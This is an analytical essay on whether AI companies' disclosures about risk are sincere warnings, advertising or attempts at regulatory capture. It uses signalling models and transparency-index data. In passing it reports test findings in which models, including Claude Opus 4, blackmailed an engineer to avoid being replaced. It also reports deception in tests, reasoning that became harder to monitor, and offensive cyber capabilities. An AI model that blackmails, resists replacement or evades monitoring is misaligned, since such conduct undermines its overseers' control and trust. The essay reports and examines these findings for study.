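Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, offered two explanations for why Amodei warns about AGI and still works on it. Either he is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he has a "huge superiority complex" and thinks only he is enlightened enough to have AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. These accusations differ because a person with a superiority complex could sincerely believe every warning and still ask for rules that leave his own company in charge.

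### One announcement, two audiences

Both charges are complicated by the fact that investors and regulators read the same announcement. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) analyses a similar problem, in which a firm knows more about its prospects than outsiders do and raises money on terms that a rival can also see. Terms that reveal good prospects please investors but may prompt the rival to compete harder.

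Their main result is that, in the reasonable equilibria, the financing maximizes the firm's gross profit, averaged over the good and bad news it might have. The intuition is that investors who cannot tell strong firms from weak ones pay too much for some and too little for others, and these errors cancel out on average. The effects of the competitor's reaction do not cancel out, so that reaction largely determines whether the firm reveals what it knows.

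For a dangerous-capability result, the second audience is the regulator. The 1988 model concerns financing terms, not test results, so it carries over only loosely, but the steps are similar:

1. A company finds that its model can carry out cyberattacks, and publishes the result.
2. Customers and investors infer that the model is good at software in general, which adds G to the company's value.
3. Regulators read the same result and impose rules or restrictions, which cost the company C.
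4. The rules also hold back its rivals, which is worth K to the company.

A company profits from publishing if G + K is greater than C. If G is $20 billion, C is $30 billion and K is $5 billion, it loses $5 billion by publishing. If K were $15 billion, it would gain $5 billion, but the rules alone would still cost it more than they brought in. A company in that position would advertise the danger and lobby against the rules. The capture charge requires the stronger condition that K is greater than C, so that the company wants the rules for their own sake.

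Exaggerating the danger can help a company if investors are easier to convince than regulators. If both are equally easy to convince, it doesn't help, because the gain and the loss grow together. In the case where publishing loses $5 billion, suppose investors are 80% convinced and regulators only 50%. The company then gains $16 billion from investors and loses $12.5 billion through regulation, a net gain of $3.5 billion. A company could also tell the two audiences different things in private, which is a reason to examine its lobbying record.

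A company that alarms a government can face severe restrictions on its products. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export control directive ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model. The directive came two months after Anthropic had publicly warned about an earlier Mythos model. The timing does not prove that the warning prompted the directive, but a company that planned to profit from fear would have had to allow for such a response.

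### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The company warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

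Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The announcement was a warning, but it also served much of the purpose of a product launch. In it, Anthropic said that the model had the highest scores of any yet developed on a variety of coding tasks, and that the company eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale.

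Within a week of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play" that had worked, and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. He also wrote, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, that the people who were panicking were right about the underlying problem. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million, but granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic was actually giving away $100 million of usage, though it would charge for later use. Schneier noted that OpenAI soon announced that its own model was just as scary and that it would hold the model back too. One would expect this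 either if frightening announcements attract customers or if both companies had built dangerous models.

LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's*. This accuses Anthropic of fooling itself rather than deliberately fooling the public. He was responding to the security company Aisle's claim that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis. Others found the restriction on Mythos credible, including the independent developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised concerns that the capabilities were real and that a private company now held so much power.

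The British government's AI Security Institute then tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer version later did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

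Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, exploiting software flaws and finding them. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. In June, Schneier (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better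 than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has therefore held up well, but its claim about finding them may have been too strong.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

These results show that much of what Anthropic said was true, but not why it said it. A company would publish a warning whether it sincerely feared its model or wanted to show it off. Distinguishing these motives requires cases where they would lead a company to act differently.

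Cost is one such case, since an advertiser would not give up more in sales than it gained in publicity. Amodei has listed the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions, along with its refusal to sell to companies based in China, but he also pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Discussing these remarks in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. Outsiders cannot easily work out what the delay cost, because they would need to know Anthropic's sales forecast for an unrestricted release and whether it had enough computing power to serve those customers. If it did not, the delay cost it little. The restrictions have at least outlasted the publicity, since security professionals still had to apply for access to the advanced cyber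 capabilities in October, six months after the announcement.

A sincere company would also publicize dangers that make it look bad. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. This admission is less flattering than a list of flaws found with the model, but it still suggests that the model is almost too powerful to control. Equally prominent reports of careless mistakes, or of a model that was dangerous because it was unreliable, would be better evidence of sincerity.

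The way Anthropic announced Mythos Preview is mixed evidence for this view. Anthropic could have left the news to the AI Security Institute and worked with software companies more quietly, and the benchmark it highlighted compared the model with Anthropic's previous best model, not a competitor's. But for many unfixed flaws, it also published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders check later that it had the details in April. A bluffing company would have avoided this, because it would eventually be caught.

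Testing the capture charge instead requires asking whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals. On 30 November, after the IPO, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the release and internal training of dangerous models, and called for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. In a message that Hot Air reproduced, he added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Such rules would restrict Anthropic at least as much as a startup, though they might also stop a rival from overtaking it.

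A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn is harder to reconcile with Sacks's version of the charge. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering with his list of costly decisions, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and appeared to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz reports this objection and judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. According to his *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly, in exchange for a generally stronger national standard. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too heavy, whereas Mowshowitz finds its proposal too light. An established company could profit from either kind of rule, so anyone who accuses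 Anthropic of capture should say in advance which rules the company could support that would disprove the accusation.

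## The view that candour about risk pays

AI companies, unlike their critics, argue that openness about risk wins customers and recruits, and that publishing safety work pushes rivals to publish theirs. If they are right, commercial pressure should make disclosure more balanced.

### The case the companies make

Anthropic calls its version of the argument the "race to the top". Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. It concedes that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom.

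His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains the mechanism. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract researchers. When a candidate joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

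The argument about customers is that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Amodei told Fortune this, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A bank that lets an AI agent move money, for example, has good reason to care how often the agent exceeds its instructions. But this demand is mainly a reason to build reliable models. It favours candour only if customers use published failures to judge suppliers sensibly, and some may choose the supplier that has published the fewest.

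OpenAI gives different reasons. Its 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would make it publish less research, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter presented this sharing as a public good, not a way to win customers. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how much better its models had become at predicting text during pretraining. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it asked other developers to do the same so that the industry could use the figures to pace itself.

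Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, argues that one company's defences against model theft are much less effective if other developers lack them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that models anyone can download should be safer because more people can examine them. He added that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models. Outsiders can test a downloaded model, but that doesn't tell them what Meta found in its own tests.

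Anthropic does not claim that competition is enough. Amodei has called for transparency laws that would bind every frontier company (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and he wrote in his November essay that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. One reason competition is not enough, as *Don't rely on a race to the top* explains, is that it fixes problems that annoy customers, sometimes within days, but customers may never notice a rare and catastrophic flaw.

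There is some evidence that rivals copy one another. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon promised OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in. However, Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

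The companies' safety policies are weaker evidence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the policies are similar. He also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for revenue and contracts.

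### When a costly action is convincing

Any company can say it is careful. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an action can make such a claim believable. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make workers more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

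Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least an amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises any worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive ones y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will get that much education. Employers can then infer productivity from education, which they couldn't do if education cost everyone the same.

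Suppose that a reputation for care is worth $3 billion to any AI company. Letting in outside evaluators costs a careful company $1 billion, but costs a careless one $5 billion because the evaluators find far more that it has to fix. Only the careful company will let them in, so customers can infer from that decision that it is careful. Customers learn nothing from a delay that costs either company $2 billion, since both would accept that cost for the reputation.

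Publishing test results can work like letting in evaluators, because a careless company will have more failures to report. But this only works if all companies run equally demanding tests. Otherwise a company that searches hard for problems will report more of them than one that barely looks, and customers may wrongly conclude that the second company is safer.

Amodei lists nine costly decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back general release of its Mythos-class models from February to June. The list also includes Anthropic's long risk reports and system cards, and its biological safeguards, which he says are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as an argument against buying from Anthropic. The rivals' use of this argument supports his claim about cost, but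 it also suggests that caution puts some customers off.

### Bad news and the fear of lawsuits

Companies may also disclose bad news to avoid being sued for hiding it, as the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner argued in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994). If the share price falls sharply when bad earnings come out, shareholders may sue managers for not warning them sooner. Analysts and fund managers may also stop trusting a company that surprises them. Among the 93 Nasdaq companies Skinner studied, managers gave early warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but early news of fewer than 10% of other results.

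The same reasoning can apply to a failed safety test. Suppose publishing the result would reduce a company's value by $2 billion. If the company stays silent, the result comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then loses the $2 billion plus another $4 billion in damages and lost trust. Silence costs q × $6 billion on average, so publishing is cheaper only if q is more than one third.

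The companies Skinner studied could not hide bad earnings for long, because they soon had to report quarterly results. Their managers could choose only when to break the news. An AI company, however, may be able to keep a failed internal test secret indefinitely. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make AI companies more candid about problems that customers, outside testers or former employees are likely to expose than about those they can keep secret.

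It also gives companies a strong reason to fill a prospectus with warnings. Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's used 38 of more than 250, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warns that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. But long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length may reflect legal caution more than a willingness to volunteer bad news elsewhere.

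### Admissions in model reports

Voluntary reports are a better test of the companies' case. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described an experiment in which the model, working as an assistant at an invented company, read emails saying that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and reported that the model usually used milder methods, such as pleading, when it could.

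Publishing this made Anthropic easier to criticise, but the company has continued to discuss the subject. Komosion notes that Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) again acknowledged blackmail and deception in tests of Claude.

But a company can also look good when it reports a failure found in a test, because blackmail makes its model seem cunning and shows that its testing was thorough. A month after the system card, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported that models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also resorted to blackmail in a similar test, at rates of about 80% or more. Anthropic then got credit for discovering an industry-wide problem, though the first finding had been an embarrassing one about Claude.

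In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, had become harder to monitor. This admission is less easy to present as a boast. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, partly to catch it planning to cheat or deceive, so the change gives businesses a reason to hesitate before trusting the model with unsupervised work. Still, OpenAI may have expected readers to ask about it, which in Dye's model is a reason to disclose even a bad result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written partly by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had urged developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored and publish the results.

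In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. The company was about to go public, and Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as presenting AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business plan. A doubling would have supported that plan but also strengthened the case for restricting the company, so the finding was convenient with regulators even if it disappointed investors.

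METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two findings measure different things and may both be right, but the system card alone would have left readers less worried. They know about METR's estimate because Anthropic gave METR access.

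The main objection to all this evidence is that companies choose which failures to publish, and outsiders don't know how many they withheld. Mowshowitz thinks risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but that a company could easily satisfy a legal requirement for such reports without being candid. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, alongside the policy it treats as its real one.

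### The pause pledge and the pacing essays

Anthropic has changed its promises about its own conduct as competition has grown. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if it could not make a model adequately safe, but it dropped that unilateral pledge in February 2026. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, Max Tegmark, founder of the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case.

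Anthropic argued in its defence that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei similarly argues that the race to the top depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier, though he concedes in a footnote to his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. A company can be candid about a danger without promising to stop, and the new policy commits Anthropic to more disclosure, through published risk reports, but less restraint.

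Amodei argued in his September essay that the industry must slow down. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those involved in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

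In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that the proposal came from the company winning the race as it prepared to list its shares. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress, so the release did not break a promise, but it suggested that the slowdown would not immediately stop Anthropic from releasing a product.

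By November Anthropic was taking further steps on its own. As well as delaying pretraining of its next model, it paused the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to build more capable ones.

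Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because none of them saw the original training schedule. It also found that Anthropic's S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic presented it to the public as an act of responsibility only after the listing. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved some date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

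Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain much of the rise. Even if the essay's announcement of a delay was profitable, it could still be a good signal in Spence's model, where the more productive workers also gain from their education. But a careless company could have announced the same delay and made the same profit, because nobody could check the announcement.

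### Candour when it becomes expensive

If the companies' case is right, they will keep publishing bad news even when it loses them sales, funding or political favour, because they expect a reputation for honesty to be worth more in the long run. If commercial pressure favours capability news, they should publish less bad news as those losses grow. If they use danger as advertising, they should be candid only about threats that make their models look impressive.

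Anthropic's conduct partly tests whether a company will speak about risk when doing so could lose it political favour. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. Trump had already rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, but Amodei still asked for stricter rules in November. These were opinions about policy, however, and a company could lose some political favour by expressing them and still not disclose its own failed tests.

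Stronger evidence would be a company publishing a serious failure that didn't make its models look impressive, shortly before a funding round and when outsiders were unlikely to discover it. The companies' argument also implies that candour should be greatest where customers care most about reliability, so Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, should disclose more than Meta, which relies on advertising. If a company stayed candid for years with no sign of a commercial return, its leaders' convictions would explain this better than its incentives. Amodei seems to think convictions are also necessary. In a 2025 interview, he called for "more people willing to go against their own interests", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*.

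## How much companies report about capabilities and about risks

The three views imply different patterns in model reports. If commercial pressure favours capability news, companies should publish full benchmark results but patchy results on risk. If talk of danger is good for business, they should publish plenty about cyberattacks and bioweapons and little about duller problems such as bias or water use. If candour is good for business, companies with demanding customers should report risks about as fully as capabilities.

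Researchers have counted companies' disclosures in several ways. Most companies publish test results on capabilities more readily than on risks. Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions, but how they compare with their rivals depends heavily on which risks the researchers count.

### Capabilities and risks on one scale

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator if it has made public a particular piece of information about its flagship model. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The index was published in December 2025 and is the latest edition. It covers models that companies had chosen as their flagships by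 May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced them.

On average, the companies scored 40% on the four capability indicators and 32% on the five risk indicators. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether disclosure is lopsided, but the two groups cover partly different topics. One capability indicator covers how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to measure it, which no company discloses adequately. Two risk indicators cover outside evaluators. Only three questions appear in both groups, and the gap is wider on those.

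| What the company disclosed | For capabilities | For risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the capabilities it trained for, or the risks it considered | 7 of 13 companies | 9 of 13 |
| Results of tests run before release, published at release | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

On these three alone, companies earned 54% of the available points for capabilities and 36% for risks. The difference comes almost entirely from the middle row. Every company except the image generator Midjourney published capability results with its model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did the same for risks. Five others, including Google and Meta, listed the risks they had considered but earned no point for test results on them. Similarly, eight companies listed their safeguards, but only three published results on how well they worked.

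Consistent with the first view, Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report more about capabilities than risks because capability results help market a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Their count cannot show whether companies withheld risk results for this reason or whether some never ran the tests.

The picture changes if one looks only at the five frontier companies.

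| Company | Capabilities | Risks | All 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 60% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 60% | 35 |
| Google | 25% | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 50% | 20% | 31 |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 14 |
| Average of these five | 30% | 32% | 33 |
| Average of all 13 | 40% | 32% | 41 |

The averages for these five companies are almost equal, so the 8-point gap in the index comes from the other eight. Anthropic and OpenAI score much higher on risks than on capabilities. Both publish risk results and name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, but neither says which capabilities it specifically trained for. Each group has so few questions that a single answer moves a company's score by 20 or 25 points.

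The near-equality also hides a difference in the middle row of the first table. All five frontier companies published capability results at release, but only two published risk results. Google, Meta and xAI therefore show a clear bias toward capabilities if only test results count, but the bias across the five companies is much smaller if lists, results and the names of evaluators count equally.

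Dangerous-capability results make the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI in particular harder to interpret, because the index has no separate category for them. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons would count as risk information. A critic who thinks that looking dangerous helps sell a model could say that part of the 60% is advertising. Testing that claim would require separating risk results that make a model look powerful from those that make it look faulty, which the index does not do.

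### What companies keep most private

Companies scored lowest on topics other than risk, averaging 15% on the properties of their training data, 25% on how people use their models and 26% on computing. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said what their models cost to build. IBM gave about $10 million and Writer between $7 million and $8 million. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article announcing the index, says the 13 companies as a group share little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

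Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld its computing figures partly because rivals could use them to infer its methods, and its training data sources partly because attackers might plant false material in them. On environmental impact, Google cited the lack of an industry standard for reporting. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what they trained on.

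These answers fit the narrower version of the first view, in which a company announces its results but keeps its methods secret. They also explain some of the silence about resources, even if companies have no wish to conceal harm, because rivals can roughly estimate how much computing a training run took from the electricity it used. That excuse is weaker for a company that could publish its annual electricity use for all its models combined.

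As Dye's model suggests, an open refusal to disclose a figure is also better for readers than silence, because they learn that the figure exists. But the same sentence repeated 27 times gives them little information.

### The fall since 2024

The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 (the paper's abstract rounds it down to 40), but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and left only nine unchanged. They also deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a company earned a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, however incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

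The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025 and scored 22 on average. Without them, the 2025 average is 49. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because companies can use these reports to publish information for the first time. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote.

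Still, some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It explained in its GPT-4 system card how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules, but said far less about enforcement in its o3 card. Meta described the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should handle with care, but published no equivalent for Llama 4. Meta's total score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, despite the harder questions.

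Two of these examples concern safeguards and one concerns a supplier. They are good evidence that OpenAI and Meta disclosed less, but they are too few to show that risk information shrank faster than capability information.

### Company choice and commercial incentive

Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about transparency, and less on industry-wide pressures. Their main evidence is the spread of scores, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, including training data and computing, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's full marks show that the market does not make this kind of openness impossible.

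This is a strong argument against the idea that one pressure affects every company equally, but companies can also differ because their incentives differ. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers, all sell their models mainly to other businesses. The four companies with this business model averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and may want to see evidence about them. IBM advertises its models on this basis. It also has less to lose from openness, since few rivals are likely to be eager to learn how a model that cost $10 million was built.

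The frontier companies' scores are much closer together. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. This explanation is based on incentives, so it fits poorly with their general conclusion. Company priorities explain the gap between IBM and xAI better than they explain why these five companies scored so similarly.

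If the companies' own argument is right, Anthropic, with its business customers, should be more open about risk than Meta. The scores fit this fairly well, since Anthropic scored 60% on risks and Meta 20%. However, OpenAI also scored 60% despite its very large consumer business, and Amazon, which sells its models to businesses, scored only 40%.

The same data allow a rough check on fundraising. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into six established firms (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI) and seven startups. Most startups depend more on outside investors, so if fundraising biases disclosure, the gap between capabilities and risks should be larger among them. It is smaller:

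| Group | Capabilities | Risks | All 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six established firms | 46% | 30% | 41 |
| Seven startups | 36% | 34% | 40 |

xAI is a doubtful member of the first group, since it counts as established largely because it includes the social network X. Moving it to the startups leaves a gap of 14 points among the established firms and 4 among the startups, so the direction stays the same. This is weak evidence against the fundraising explanation. The groups are tiny, the scores rest on nine questions, and the companies differ in many other ways. It does make it hard to argue that a need for investors' money is the main reason companies publish few risk results, because Google and Meta have less need of it than almost anyone.

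### Bias, pollution and working conditions

The transparency index measures only whether a company reported on risks in general. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines seven specific topics in 186 reports that developers published when they released models: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It also covers 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders.

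Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A source with nothing on the topic scored 0, and one with only a statement such as "we check for bias" would score 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret scored 3. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

The scores exaggerate a real contrast between developers' reports and outside papers. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a developer's report gets a zero for privacy if it never mentions it, but an outside paper does not. A company that scores 3 for full detail on two topics and ignores the other five averages 6/7, or about 0.86, while an academic who studies one topic equally thoroughly gets 3. The scores therefore show that developers leave out most of these topics,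 but they are much weaker evidence of how good developers are at the evaluations they do publish. The 0.77 figure may also be too high for launch reports, because the study's quarterly figures for those alone average 0.56.

Those quarterly figures fall and then partly recover.

| Models released in | Number of models | All seven topics | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
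| July–September 2023 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Quarterly figures based on four or eleven models can change a lot depending on which companies released models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. Environmental reporting has not recovered, and a lack of methods probably doesn't explain this, since companies were doing it in 2022. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation work at all, so reporting on it had little room to decline.

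The company ranking is almost the reverse of the transparency index's ranking on risks. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. Anthropic scored above 1 on bias and sensitive content, but 0.11 on privacy and zero on environmental costs. The averages cover several years of models, so Meta and Google still get credit for old reports. Even so, a company that scores high on one kind of risk information can score low on another, so any claim that a company is "open about risk" should specify which risks.

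Research papers show a similar division. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and on testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The paper also identified gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features, and copyright. In several of these areas, a finding could become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that published it. The best data in those areas also come from customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

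This pattern gives some support to the view that companies prefer to study dangers that make them look impressive. A company that studies whether its model might deceive its developers seems to be doing advanced research, while one that studies whether its chatbot is addictive seems to have a defective product. But alignment researchers would want to study deception even if it didn't help sell products, and many joined these companies to do so.

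### What developers said about their reasons

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority at the moment and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another interviewee, discussing environmental impact, said "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

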